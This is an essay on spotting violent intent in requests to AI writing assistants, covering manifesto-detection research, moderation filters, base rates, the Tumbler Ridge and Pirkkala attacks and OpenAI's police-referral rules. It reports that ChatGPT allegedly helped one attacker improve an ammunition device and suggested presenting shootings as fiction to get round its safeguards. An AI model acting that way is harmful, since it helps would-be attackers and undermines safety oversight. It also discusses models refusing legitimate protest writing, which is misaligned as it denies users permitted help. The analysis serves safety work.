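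- Kinship language for the author's own group (their sign of identity fusion), dehumanisation, justification of violence and calls to violence separated the authors most clearly. Together they have a weight of 0.54, or about 0.14 each.
- Slurs, demonisation and the dismissal of peaceful methods separated them less clearly. They have a weight of 0.25, or about 0.08 each.
- Existential threat, conspiracy, inevitable war, martyrdom and violent role models did not separate them significantly. The researchers kept these because earlier studies considered them important, and gave them a weight of 0.21, or about 0.04 each.

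Each group's weight is the average of its share of the twelve markers and a score for statistical significance, which the researchers set at 0.75, 0.25 and 0 for the three groups. The first group's share is 0.33, so its weight is 0.54. The evidence supports giving the first group more weight, but the exact figures are the researchers' choice.

Ebner and colleagues then searched the messages of six online groups for words and phrases associated with each marker. The table shows two of the twelve markers, as percentages of all messages, and the final scores.

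| Online group | Kinship language | Slurs | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron March, a neo-Nazi forum with members in terrorist groups | 0.86% | 2.75% | 88 |
| Charlottesville 2.0, used to organise a white supremacist rally in 2017 | 0.42% | 2.47% | 36 |
| Anticom, a militant white supremacist chat group | 0.11% | 2.10% | 28 |
| The Right Server, a far-right chat group | 0.17% | 1.36% | 18 |
| FootballForums.net, for British football fans | 0.14% | 0.04% | 4 |
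| Third Hour, for Mormons | 0.06% | 0.00% | 1 |

The order matches what the researchers knew about each group's links to violence, and they regard this as preliminary evidence that the index works. Multiplying each marker's percentage by its weight and by 100 gives the points it contributes, and these add up to within about a point of the published scores. For Charlottesville 2.0, slurs contribute 20 of the 36 points (2.47 × 0.08 × 100) and kinship language only 6. Slurs also supply more than half the points for Anticom and The Right Server.

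Counting only slurs would have put all six groups in the same order, while counting only kinship language would have ranked the football fans above Anticom, whose members shared manuals for making explosives. The result is therefore weak support for the theory that inspired the index. According to the theory, fusion is also dangerous in combination with a perceived threat, but the index is a weighted sum, so kinship language adds the same amount to the score whether or not the group feels threatened.

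Separating neo-Nazis from football fans is not very difficult. A harder test would include peaceful groups whose members call one another brother and talk about fighting, such as the martial arts teams Ebner and colleagues suggest. They also didn't test the differences between the groups statistically. They propose using the index to decide which groups deserve a closer look, and say it can't replace human investigation.

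The index already depended on a lot of human work. Searches for dehumanising words also returned conversations about real animals, and searches for kinship words returned messages about people's actual families, so the researchers reviewed samples by hand to remove false matches.

In *Cognitive Linguistic Identity Fusion Score (CLIFS)*, Wright, An and Ahn (2025) tested the index without this correction. They divided the same fifteen manifestos into passages of about 300 words and used 1,971 of them, split equally among violent, extreme and moderate texts. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines how many passages of each kind a method finds with how often its labels are right. A perfect method scores 1. The index scored 0.18, the same as a program would score by giving every passage the same label.

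The markers were more useful than that suggests. When Wright and colleagues trained a classifier on the index's components instead of using its fixed weights, it scored 0.53. Replacing the fusion component with their own measure raised the score to 0.62. Their measure hides words such as "I" and "me" and uses a language model to estimate how well words for the group would fit in the gaps. It also hides the group words and tests "I" and "me" in their place. The two kinds of words should be more interchangeable if the writer is fused with the group. But passages from one manifesto could appear in both the training and the test material, so some of the improvement may again come from recognising authors.

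### Comparing each text with its neighbours

Kahr and Strembeck report the highest accuracy on a wide range of attackers' writing in *Psycholinguistic and Structural Features in Manifestos of Violent Offenders*. They collected 156 texts by mass shooters and lone attackers, including manifestos, letters and diaries, and 624 control texts. Half the controls were emotional or argumentative, such as sermons, political speeches, customer complaints and campaign groups' manifestos. The rest were everyday texts such as recipes, jokes and weather reports.

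The researchers measured hundreds of features with LIWC, the Grievance Dictionary and a similar tool, and kept the 55 that best separated the three kinds of text. They then built a network by linking texts with very similar writing styles, and trained a model to classify each text from its own features and those of the texts linked to it. This could help classify a short note that contains few telling words but closely resembles known attackers' writing.

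The model correctly classified 114 of the 117 texts held back for testing (97.4 per cent). Only 17 of the 117 were by attackers. The other 100 were controls, too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. Even if the model had wrongly flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 3 per cent. About half of the controls were also everyday texts, such as recipes, which are easy to tell from a manifesto without a classifier.

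Kahr and Strembeck also used the trained model to sort all 780 texts into 57 clusters. Twelve consisted mainly of attackers' texts, and there was little mixing with the controls, though one cluster contained two attackers' texts and 16 emotional controls. However, they had trained the model to separate the three kinds of text, so clusters based on it were bound to look fairly distinct. When they plotted the texts by linguistic features alone, the three kinds largely overlapped. Kahr and Strembeck accept that other control texts could produce different results. Several hundred angry leaflets by tenants and strikers would be good controls for a repeat of the study.

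### The filters that AI services run

AI companies mostly build their filters from language models, which process words in context. Such a filter can, in principle, score "They were heroes" and "They were not heroes" very differently.

Many filters have fixed categories. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation endpoint, a service that scores a text from 0 to 1 in each category. The 2024 version has 13 categories, including hate, harassment, violence and illicit behaviour, but none for extremism or terrorism. A manifesto full of threats against a minority would probably score highly for threatening hate. A calm essay on why a certain minister has to die fits the categories less clearly. A news report of a massacre may score highly for violence because that category covers descriptions of death and injury.

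Meta's Llama Guard, which developers can download, checks both users' requests and a model's answers. It has no separate extremism category either, but its category for violent crimes includes terrorism and covers text that encourages or endorses such crimes. That is closer to what a developer needs to detect attack manifestos, but the category would also cover a good deal of fiction, and perhaps David Walker's *Appeal*.

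Meta reported that Llama Guard 3, released in 2024, wrongly flagged 4 per cent of harmless English texts in its tests, and between 2 and 6 per cent in seven other languages. Meta tested Llama Guard 4, released in 2025, on different material, and it caught 69 per cent of the prohibited English texts but only 43 per cent of those in other languages. OpenAI reported that its 2024 moderation model performed 42 per cent better than the previous one in a test covering 40 languages, but this comparison doesn't show how often the model makes mistakes. All these figures are averages over many kinds of content, so we can learn little from them about political writing.

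Research on older hate-speech classifiers suggests where mistakes are likely. *HateCheck* (Röttger et al., 2021) found that Google's Perspective wrongly flagged most of the test sentences that quoted hateful language to condemn it. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Newer filters may do better, but a developer should test for both problems, because political leaflets often quote opponents and many people write to their neighbours in dialect.

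Another kind of filter reads a policy written by the developer and decides whether a text breaks it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, works this way and also produces its reasoning. Zentropi's CoPE is smaller and returns only a verdict. Its makers trained it on the same texts under contradictory policies so that it could not succeed by learning which texts generally look bad.

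These filters have no extremism category of their own, so a developer can write one that suits its purpose. For drafts, the policy might be:

> Flag text that urges or celebrates violence against people living today. Do not flag insults, boycotts, blockades or praise for historical revolts. Do not flag quotations that the writer condemns.

This policy would not cover the Tarn Quay declaration, but it would cover the version that argues for killing a director. If a government banned an organisation, the developer could change the policy within hours without retraining the model. But unclear wording would produce inconsistent results. The result for the Ostley leaflet, for example, depends on whether burning an empty depot counts as violence against people and whether 1981 counts as historical.

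The models sometimes misapply even clear policies. When OpenAI gave gpt-oss-safeguard several policies at once, the larger version was correct under all of them a little less than half the time. That test is much stricter than judging one leaflet under one policy. However, OpenAI also says that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can be more accurate. The policy-reading model is also slower and more expensive, so it makes sense to run a fast filter first and use the slower model only on the texts the filter flags.

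### Ten attackers in a million requests

A better filter would help, but would-be attackers are so rare that even a very good one would mostly flag other people. In an invented example, 10 out of 1,000,000 drafting requests come from would-be attackers, and a filter catches 95 per cent of those 10 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag about 10,000 requests, of which only 9 or 10 would come from attackers.

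- True alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000
- Share of alarms that are true: 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 10,000) ≈ 0.1 per cent

Roughly one alarm in 1,050 would point to an attacker. Overall accuracy is almost meaningless for events this rare. The test is about 99 per cent accurate, but a program that never raised an alarm would be 99.999 per cent accurate, since it would be wrong about only ten requests.

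The base rate, the share of requests that come from attackers, explains most of this. Van der Vegt and colleagues' classifier also wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of harmless texts, but 43 per cent of its alarms were correct. In their collection, one text in 150 came from an attacker, compared with one in 100,000 here.

Nobody knows the real base rate for an AI assistant, but nearly all alarms would still be false even if the guess were moderately too low. If there were 100 would-be attackers instead of 10, about one alarm in 106 would be true.

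For half the alarms to be true, the filter could produce only 9.5 false alarms among the 999,990 harmless requests, or about 1 in 105,000. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a filter was this good, a developer would have to run it on about 315,000 harmless drafts without any false alarms. Kahr and Strembeck's test included 100 control texts.

Adding a second test is more useful if it relies on different evidence from the first, such as what the user has said about a plan. If the second test had the same error rates as the first and their mistakes were unrelated, both tests would flag about 9 attackers and 100 other people, so one alarm in 12 would be correct. Real filters tend to make mistakes on the same texts, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

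### Why the text is easier to judge than its author

Detecting texts that call for killing people is easier than detecting attackers, partly because such texts are less rare. Novelists, students, trolls and propagandists all ask for them. Suppose, again inventing the figure, that 2,000 of the million requests are for text that urges or celebrates violence against people. A test with the same error rates would catch 1,900 of them and wrongly flag about 9,980 other requests, so 16 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.1 per cent would raise that share to about two-thirds. If the test were looking for the ten attackers instead, about 99 per cent of its alarms would still be false after the same improvement.

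People can judge from a draft's text whether it calls for violence. Two people who compare the same draft with the policy usually agree, which gives a developer thousands of labelled examples for training and testing. Evidence of what the author will do usually lies outside the draft. Researchers can label a text as an attacker's only after an attack or a foiled plot, so they have a few hundred examples at most.

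Violent language isn't a reliable sign of the more dangerous author. Ryan Scrivens, whose work Ebner and colleagues cite, compared the Stormfront posts of violent and non-violent extremists. The non-violent extremists had written more posts about ideology and personal grievances, and more that tried to mobilise others for violence.

A company should therefore not treat a content filter's flag as a prediction. A score of 0.9 for violence means that a text strongly resembles ones people have labelled violent, but it gives almost no information about the chance that its author will hurt anyone.

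## Reading the conversation, and when to involve people

A draft gives little evidence about what its author will do, but the rest of the conversation can give more, because most users also explain what the draft is for, ask follow-up questions and come back the next day. Suppose a man asks for help shortening the Tarn Quay declaration, in which a fishing town announces a boycott of the port company's dock. He also asks what time one of the company's directors walks to work, and how an earlier attacker got his manifesto into the newspapers. He wants the declaration to go online at 8.10 next Tuesday, whether or not he is at his computer. Then he asks for help with a note telling his sister that she can keep the dog.

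The declaration is still a harmless call for a boycott, but the rest of the conversation suggests that its author may be about to kill someone.

### What the other messages add

Each of those details has an ordinary explanation. Campaigners name directors because directors make decisions, and every demonstration has a date. Press officers schedule announcements. Farmers and hunters ask about guns, and students ask about past attackers. Even a farewell in political writing can be innocent, since protesters who plan to block a gate may expect some time in jail.

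The most important question is whether the details concern the same event. If a user wants a declaration to go online at 8.10, the time the director walks to work, the schedule suggests an attack rather than a publicity campaign. A user who asks in March about the Christchurch shooting and in October about deer rifles has given much weaker evidence, although a program that counted danger signs would score both users about the same.

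The surrounding messages can also make a draft less worrying. If a user asks for a killer's manifesto after forty chapters of a detective novel in which the killer has already appeared, the manifesto is probably part of the novel. A user could write the novel as a pretext, but few people would do that much work to get a manifesto.

Real conversations are often more ambiguous. In December 2025 a 19-year-old shot a student outside a high school in Stewartville, Minnesota, and then killed himself. Riedman's *ChatGPT advised school shooter before rural Minnesota attack* reports that a week earlier the shooter had asked ChatGPT whether a man who kills, repents and then kills himself goes to heaven or hell. A theology student could ask the same question, but it mentions suicide, so the person asking may need help whether or not he is a danger to anyone else.

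A lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University describes signs that built up over months. The complaint alleges that the gunman discussed Nazism, earlier mass shootings and his own loneliness with ChatGPT, and shared pictures of his guns. On the day of the attack, he allegedly asked about sentencing. The family of one victim says the chatbot failed to "connect the dots". These are a plaintiff's allegations, but a filter that processes one message at a time would be unable to connect signs spread across several messages.

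### Leakage and the eight warning behaviours

Threat assessment means judging whether a particular person is moving towards violence. Its practitioners look closely for leakage, which is when a would-be attacker reveals to others an intent to do harm. In 2002 the US Secret Service and Department of Education published a study of 37 school attacks. In 81 per cent of them, at least one other person had known that the attacker was considering or planning an attack. Only 17 per cent of the attackers had threatened their target directly.

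Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014), in *Bombing Alone*, found something similar among 119 lone-actor terrorists. About 64 per cent had told family or friends what they intended, and 59 per cent had produced letters or public statements about their beliefs before the event. The FBI's *Lone Offender* (2019), a study of 52 attackers in the United States, found that 96 per cent had produced writings or videos for other people to see. The FBI's figure is probably higher because it covers a wider range of material.

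Like most of the research on manifestos, these studies have no comparison group, and everyone who asks for help with an open letter also puts beliefs in writing. After an attack, investigators read the attacker's diaries and interview his friends, but nobody does this for people who never attacked anyone.

The research also concerns disclosures to people rather than chatbots. Someone who tells a friend about a plan may want to be stopped or admired, while someone who tells a chatbot may be treating it as a private diary or want help with the plan. Nobody has established how often would-be attackers confide in chatbots.

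TRAP-18, the checklist that Kupper and Meloy applied to manifestos, is meant for professionals who have a whole case file. Eight of its 18 items are "warning behaviours", which suggest that violence may be close.

| Warning behaviour | Meaning | Possible trace in a drafting conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Research, planning or preparation for an attack | Questions about a building's entrances |
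| Fixation | Growing preoccupation with a person or cause, while the rest of life deteriorates | Months of messages about one official |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior or as the successor of earlier attackers | "Make it sound like his manifesto" |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, often to test one's own ability | Usually none |
| Energy burst | More frequent or varied activity connected with the target | A sudden rush of requests |
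| Leakage | Telling a third party of an intent to do harm | "After Tuesday they'll understand" |
| Last resort | A belief that one must act violently, and now | "There is nothing else left to try" |
| Directly communicated threat | A threat sent to the target or the police | A request to draft one |

An assessor who finds even one of these behaviours should start actively managing the case. If the only items present are among the other ten, which include a personal grievance, dependence on an online community and mental disorder, the assessor should keep watching.

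Any company that applied that rule mechanically to chat logs would be overwhelmed, because campaigners are often preoccupied with one official and send a rush of requests before a demonstration. The checklist does have some support. In 2019 Meloy and colleagues compared 33 North American attackers with 23 people who had worried the authorities but had not attacked, and found that pathway, identification, energy burst and last resort were more common among the attackers. But everyone in that study had already come to official attention, whereas a reviewer at an AI company has to tell attackers from novelists, furious tenants and teenagers writing to shock.

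### The Pirkkala stabbing

On 20 May 2025 a 16-year-old boy stabbed three 14-year-old girls at their school in Pirkkala, Finland. All three survived, and police arrested him 12 minutes after the alarm. *AI at the Centre* (Baumgartner, 2025) reports that he emailed a manifesto to the newspaper *Iltalehti* just before the attack. He filmed the stabbings, and the footage later circulated online. A district court convicted him of three attempted murders and concluded that he had wanted to kill and to become famous.

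*Prompted to Harm* (Solea, 2025) gives the fullest account of the manifesto, which is one page of bullet points in Finnish. It begins with the date, the place and the intended victims, who were girls, and gives the motive as a wish to do something "significant" and "exciting". The boy then describes himself as an "atheist existentialist" without friends and lists his favourite games, films and playlists. He wrote that he had prepared for six months, meant to kill one person and injure at least two, and would publish the video and the manifesto. He had planned an attack before, but this time his fear of regretting inaction outweighed his doubts. The page ends with a ten-point checklist for the day of the attack.

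The boy's page gives a date, a place and victims, so it clearly isn't advocacy. But it lacks most of the markers that researchers have found in attack manifestos. He doesn't call any group his family, describe a threat or argue that violence is necessary, so an assistant looking only for ideology might have passed over the page.

The AI's role is much less clear. Solea writes that, according to news reports and the manifesto, ChatGPT helped with the writing. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1489* (2026), which collects reports on the case, says only that the boy claimed to have used ChatGPT while planning the attack. It also summarises later court reporting that police found hundreds of earlier searches or queries "described as involving AI", on subjects including stabbing, anatomy, school attacks, police procedures, hiding evidence and manifestos.

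The boy's own claim and a large number of queries are on record, but the queries as described could be conversations with ChatGPT, questions to an AI search tool, or both. The published accounts don't establish what answers he received, how often the software refused, or whether it gave him anything he couldn't have found elsewhere. Solea considers it plausible but unconfirmed that ChatGPT structured the checklist. She adds that even the references to existentialism may have come from the chatbot, and that no tool can reliably identify which parts of a text an AI wrote. According to Baumgartner, OpenAI had not publicly acknowledged by July 2025 that the boy had used ChatGPT.

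A user's questions are more useful evidence to a developer than the text they want help writing. A single question about anatomy is probably homework, but if one user asks hundreds of questions about anatomy, stabbing, school attacks and police procedure, that would be a reason for a person to review the account, though a crime novelist might ask the same questions.

### Tumbler Ridge

In the Tumbler Ridge case, people at OpenAI did read the account. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

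OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Asia Business Daily's *ChatGPT Detected Canada Mass Shooting Plot in Advance*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that she spent several days in June 2025 writing scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some recommended telling Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided the case did not meet what a spokesperson later called a "higher threshold", according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI closed the account and told no one outside the company.

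The attacker opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but it found this account only after her name became public. Two weeks after the attack, OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) wrote to Canada's AI minister that in June staff had not identified "credible and imminent planning". O'Leary said that under its newer rules, the company would refer the same account to the police.

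In her letter, she dates some of the work on those rules to "several months ago", so it probably began before the shooting. OpenAI seems not to have rechecked the accounts it had already closed. A company that lowers its threshold for calling the police should recheck its old bans, because they give it a short list of people who once worried its reviewers.

The employees who wanted to call the police were right about this user, but the decision was not obvious. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other people wrote similar scenarios that month and hurt no one, and would-be attackers are so rare that most people who write such scenarios will be harmless.

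On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California ordered that the attacker's chat logs be released on 8 December, except for material on weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) also summarises two *Mother Jones* articles, which report that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device the attacker had made and later advised her on improving it, and that it suggested presenting shootings as fiction to get round its safeguards. If the reports are accurate, OpenAI's failures included the model's answers as well as the decision about the police.

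### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how a conversation can reach the police. Automated tools, including classifiers and reasoning models, flag accounts. Trained reviewers then read the flagged activity along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the case, close the account or pass it on for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria to assess the risk. Users can appeal a ban.

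OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The user doesn't have to state a target, a means and a time, which is sensible because few people planning an attack would tell a chatbot all three. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

The word "imminent" is harder to defend. The Tumbler Ridge attack came eight months after the ban, and the Pirkkala attacker said he had prepared for six months. A reviewer who took the word literally would have had good reason not to act on either case until the last few days. OpenAI says it would now refer the Tumbler Ridge account, so it must be reading "imminent" loosely, and it would do better to say so.

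On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced a six-monthly Community Safety Report. The first edition, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. OpenAI gave one figure in advance, more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI did not say which countries received them, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Solea gives ChatGPT 400 million weekly users in 2025. Even on that older figure, OpenAI referred at most about one user in two million, which could mean that it is careful or that it misses a great deal.

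OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports. One concerned a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which informed Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies the accusation and says OpenAI supplied only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, it is a serious omission, because the replies could show whether the conversation was a role-play and whether the chatbot had introduced some of the ideas.

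In the October announcement, OpenAI also said that ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and their perpetrators, and won't reconstruct how an attacker obtained and used his weapons. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, quotes OpenAI as saying that these limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". A criminology student will therefore get less help too. ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat in which someone keeps fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats. OpenAI hasn't said how it will tell a fixated user from a novelist who spends a month writing about a killer.

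### The lawsuits

By November 2026, OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, faced 41 lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting from survivors, victims' families, the provincial government and the school district. According to McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, the plaintiffs say two employees who reviewed the account thought the user posed a credible threat. One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, compares OpenAI to a psychotherapist, arguing that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. Since the *Tarasoff* case in the 1970s, California's therapists have had a duty to protect people their patients threaten.

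OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and that it had no duty to warn anyone. It also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. The First Amendment defence fits the claims about what ChatGPT wrote better than the claim that staff should have called the police, which concerns what employees did with information they already had. The comparison with therapists may also fail, because under California law a therapist's liability for failing to protect usually depends on a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim, and a scenario of gun violence may not identify anyone.

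The court has not yet decided whether the cases can proceed. If it accepts the plaintiffs' theory, companies will have a strong financial reason to report more users, because nobody has yet had to pay damages of that size for an unnecessary call to the police. But a company could also reduce its legal risk by reviewing fewer accounts, so that its staff never know enough to have a duty to warn. A court that imposes such a duty would have to prevent that.

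### What other companies and the law require

OpenAI's rules on contacting the police are unusually detailed. Under their published terms in 2025, Anthropic, Google and Meta could give authorities information to protect people from serious harm, but the terms included no guidance on how staff should judge chatbot conversations. A user who fears being reported can switch to a downloaded Llama model, whose conversations Meta can't review.

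American law lets communications providers disclose messages in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, but generally doesn't require them to. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to notify authorities when they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Whether a private conversation with an assistant counts as hosting is unsettled.

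Canada is considering a different approach. Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot companies to have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34*, companies would also have to describe any procedures they have for alerting the police and disclose how often they use them. Outsiders could then compare companies' practices, though this requirement wouldn't set a threshold for when to alert the police.

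Critics expect the duty to describe procedures to become pressure to report. The Epoch Times commentary *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* warns that police could receive private conversations that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to read. Department of Justice Canada's legal statement, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill engages.

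### How widely companies should report

Supporters of wider reporting can point out that the police may know things a company doesn't. Reviewers at OpenAI had a chat log, but a local officer might know that the same person owns guns or that neighbours have complained, and two weak pieces of evidence can be strong together. Supporters can also argue that closing an account without telling anyone achieves little if its owner can open another, and that an unnecessary police visit does little harm compared with the murder of eight people.

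That last argument depends on the visit being harmless. Armed officers sometimes injure or kill people in a mental health crisis, and the Brazilian farmer's 54 days in custody were a serious harm if his lawyer is right. False alarms also use up police time. Most people referred to Channel, the British mentoring scheme, turned out not to need it, even though the people who referred them had met them.

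The danger of reporting political writers depends heavily on who receives the report. If a company tells a military dictatorship's police which user asked for help with a declaration of armed resistance, the police could torture that user. The company also can't control what a foreign ministry does with information the FBI passes to it. The problem is milder in democracies, but a company that reported every suspected terrorism offence in Britain would report people for placards that support Palestine Action.

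Reporting also affects users who are never reported. Jonathon Penney (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by roughly a fifth after the 2013 revelations about American surveillance, though reading them was legal. People reveal far more to an assistant than they do by reading Wikipedia, and someone frightened by his own violent thoughts may stop mentioning them if he expects to be reported to the police. He could then miss a chance to get help, and reviewers would not see the evidence they were looking for.

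These objections are strongest against reporting opinions or vague violent language, and much weaker when someone appears to be preparing to kill. Companies should therefore keep a high threshold for credibility but relax any requirement that the attack be imminent, since a credible plan for an attack in October is still worth reporting in May.

### From refusal to review to the police

The three decisions need different evidence. Whether to refuse depends on what the text would do regardless of who used it, but calling the police requires evidence about what this user is likely to do. The table gives a workable way to divide the evidence among the decisions, though no company has published a test of a similar division.

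| Decision | Enough to justify it | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the text | It urges or celebrates violence against people living today | Anger, radical aims or a call for a boycott |
| Send to a human reviewer | The user states an intent to hurt someone, or several details point to the same attack | One violent text, or an interest in past attackers |
| Tell the police | A reviewer who has read both sides of the conversation finds a credible risk that the user will kill or seriously injure someone | A high classifier score, a planned blockade or support for a banned group |

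These decisions don't have to be made in order. The man from Tarn Quay wanted help with a text that any assistant should be willing to edit, but his questions about the director call for urgent review. An assistant should refuse a propagandist who asks for a pamphlet celebrating murder, but without signs of a plan there may be nothing useful to tell the police. If the only warning sign is a farewell, the user may be suicidal and needs crisis support first.

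The reviewer should look for signs that the user doesn't plan violence as well as signs that they do. Signs that they don't include earlier chapters of a novel, a lecture plan, or a statement that the user expects to be arrested at a sit-in. When the evidence is mixed, a specialist in threat assessment can judge it better than a content moderator can. The company shouldn't wait for a complete plan, but it should be able to write down, in a sentence or two, whom it thinks the user may hurt and why it takes the threat seriously. It is not enough that the user is very angry about the port.

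A referral should contain the relevant messages and the assistant's replies, but not the user's unrelated conversations. When the local police are likely to persecute the user, the company needs senior legal and human rights advice, and should disclose only what could prevent a specific killing. The company should also record what happens after each referral. Otherwise it may know that it made 200 referrals, but not whether its reviewers are finding attackers or frightening harmless users such as novelists.

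## Choosing and writing the reply

An assistant has to reply within seconds, usually before any reviewer has looked at the conversation. Besides writing the text or refusing, it can give a reply somewhere in between, and considering that option makes several of the difficult cases easier.

### Five questions

An assistant can work through a doubtful request in this order:

1. What is the text for?
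2. Does it endorse violence against people?
3. Does it dehumanise a group?
4. Does the conversation show a plan to hurt someone?
5. What would the model add that the user lacks?

The assistant should consider purpose first because it affects what the other answers mean. A paragraph celebrating a massacre may be for use in a history lesson, a moderator's review or a leaflet. People usually make the purpose clear by asking for a flyer, a chapter or a translation. If they don't, the assistant should assume the most common use, which for political writing is to persuade other people.

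If a text meant to persuade urges or celebrates violence against people living today, the assistant should not write or improve that part. A named target makes the passage worse, but a general call to kill members of a group is enough reason to decline. The assistant should also leave out language that dehumanises a group, such as an ethnic minority, and help with the rest.

Signs in the conversation of a plan to hurt someone override all the other answers, even if the draft is as harmless as the Tarn Quay declaration.

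The assistant asks last what its help would add, because starting with that question would justify helping with almost anything. Nearly every extremist argument is already online, and the Buffalo attacker mostly copied and pasted his manifesto. The question is more useful for choosing between replies once the assistant knows what is wrong with a request. For example, correcting the spelling of a hateful paragraph adds little, but translating it gives it new readers.

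### "Manifesto", anger and radical aims

None of the five questions is about whether the user wants a "manifesto", how angry the draft is or how radical its aims are. In the earlier invented example, 10 in a million drafting requests come from would-be attackers. If half of those attackers use the word "manifesto" but only 5 per cent of other users do, a user who uses the word is ten times more likely than average to be an attacker, but the chance is still only about 1 in 10,000.

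Suppose angry language and radical aims each multiply the odds that a user is an attacker by another 1.5. An assistant that refused whenever it found all three signs would turn away about 4,400 other people for every attacker. The attacker could then ask for a "statement" instead of a manifesto.

Refusing to help users because their aims are radical would also hurt the people who most need help with persuasion. Someone who wants to abolish the monarchy, private schools or income tax needs persuasive writing more than someone who wants to keep them, because most readers start out disagreeing with them.

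### The possible replies

| Reply | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Full help | The text argues for a cause without endorsing violence against people, however angry it is |
| Help that strengthens the argument but leaves out a passage | Most of the text is acceptable, but part of it urges harm or dehumanises a group |
| Correction of language only | The user needs an accurate text, and the assistant should not make it more persuasive |
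| Analysis in place of composition | The user wants to understand, teach or detect extremist writing |
| Refusal with an alternative | The whole point of the text is to promote violence or hatred |
| Response to a person in crisis | The user may be about to hurt himself or someone else |

An assistant that leaves out a passage has to say so. In OpenAI's example of a flatmate advert with the line "no white people", the model first explains that it can't include racial exclusions and then writes the rest of the advert. A campaigner who gets back a shorter leaflet without explanation may think the assistant cut the passage for length and restore it.

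Correcting only the language is harder than it looks, because repairing the grammar of a muddled sentence can make the argument clearer and therefore stronger. The assistant can fix spelling, agreement and punctuation, but it shouldn't reorder the points or choose a more forceful verb. This reply suits an archivist preparing a transcript better than someone about to print leaflets.

### Four political requests

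Tenants in a block with a broken boiler want to declare a rent strike. They call the landlord a parasite and want the declaration to worry him. The text contains no violence, and the insult is about his conduct, so the assistant should help fully and keep the angry tone. A good draft would state when the strike starts and which repair would end it. The assistant should also mention that tenants who withhold rent can face eviction in many places, because the neighbours who sign will share that risk. If the user wants to print the landlord's home address, the assistant should suggest his office address instead. Under OpenAI's privacy rule, a model may likewise give out a mayor's office number but not her personal mobile number.

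Another user wants an essay calling for the abolition of the police. The aim is radical, but the author wants to achieve it by persuading voters and councils, so the assistant should again help fully. It doesn't have to add the case for keeping the police, though it might suggest explaining who would come if someone broke into a reader's house, since most readers will wonder. If the draft calls officers "pigs", it compares them to animals, but the word is a very old insult and policing is a chosen occupation. The word would matter much more beside a sentence about hurting officers. The assistant can point out that it may put off undecided readers, and leave the choice to the author.

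A climate group asks for a text inviting people to sit in front of an oil terminal and wait for the police. A model that took a ban on promoting crime literally would refuse. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models word their refusals, cites evidence of "blind refusal", in which models decline to help people evade a rule even if the rule is unjust or absurd. The climate group announces its blockade and expects arrests, as Martin Luther King recommended, so it isn't trying to evade anything. The assistant should write the text, and could suggest adding that participants will stay peaceful and let ambulances through, which would reassure nervous recruits and the public.

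The group's second version adds only a paragraph that praises people who disabled a contractor's bulldozers overnight and tells readers to do the same. The assistant should still help with the rest but leave out the call to sabotage. Tampering with a machine may injure the next driver who starts it, and in Britain a published call for serious damage could expose the group to prosecution for encouraging terrorism. If the user had asked for an essay on whether sabotage can ever be justified, the assistant could argue that it can, because such an essay doesn't have to tell readers to commit sabotage.

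Developers could reasonably disagree about the sabotage paragraph. Some admired movements, including the British suffragettes, destroyed property, and a firm rule against ever endorsing this would treat breaking a window like murder. But the assistant can leave out an instruction to commit sabotage without condemning sabotage, and the group can easily write that paragraph itself.

### A novel, a research project and a hateful draft

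Suppose a novelist asks for the manifesto her villain leaves behind. The assistant can't check that the novel exists, so it should choose a reply that would do little harm if the claim were false. For example, the villain might be a sacked lighthouse keeper who blames the harbour board of an invented island. The assistant can write a page in his vain, self-pitying voice and tie every complaint to the closure of the lighthouse, so that almost nobody could use the page outside the novel.

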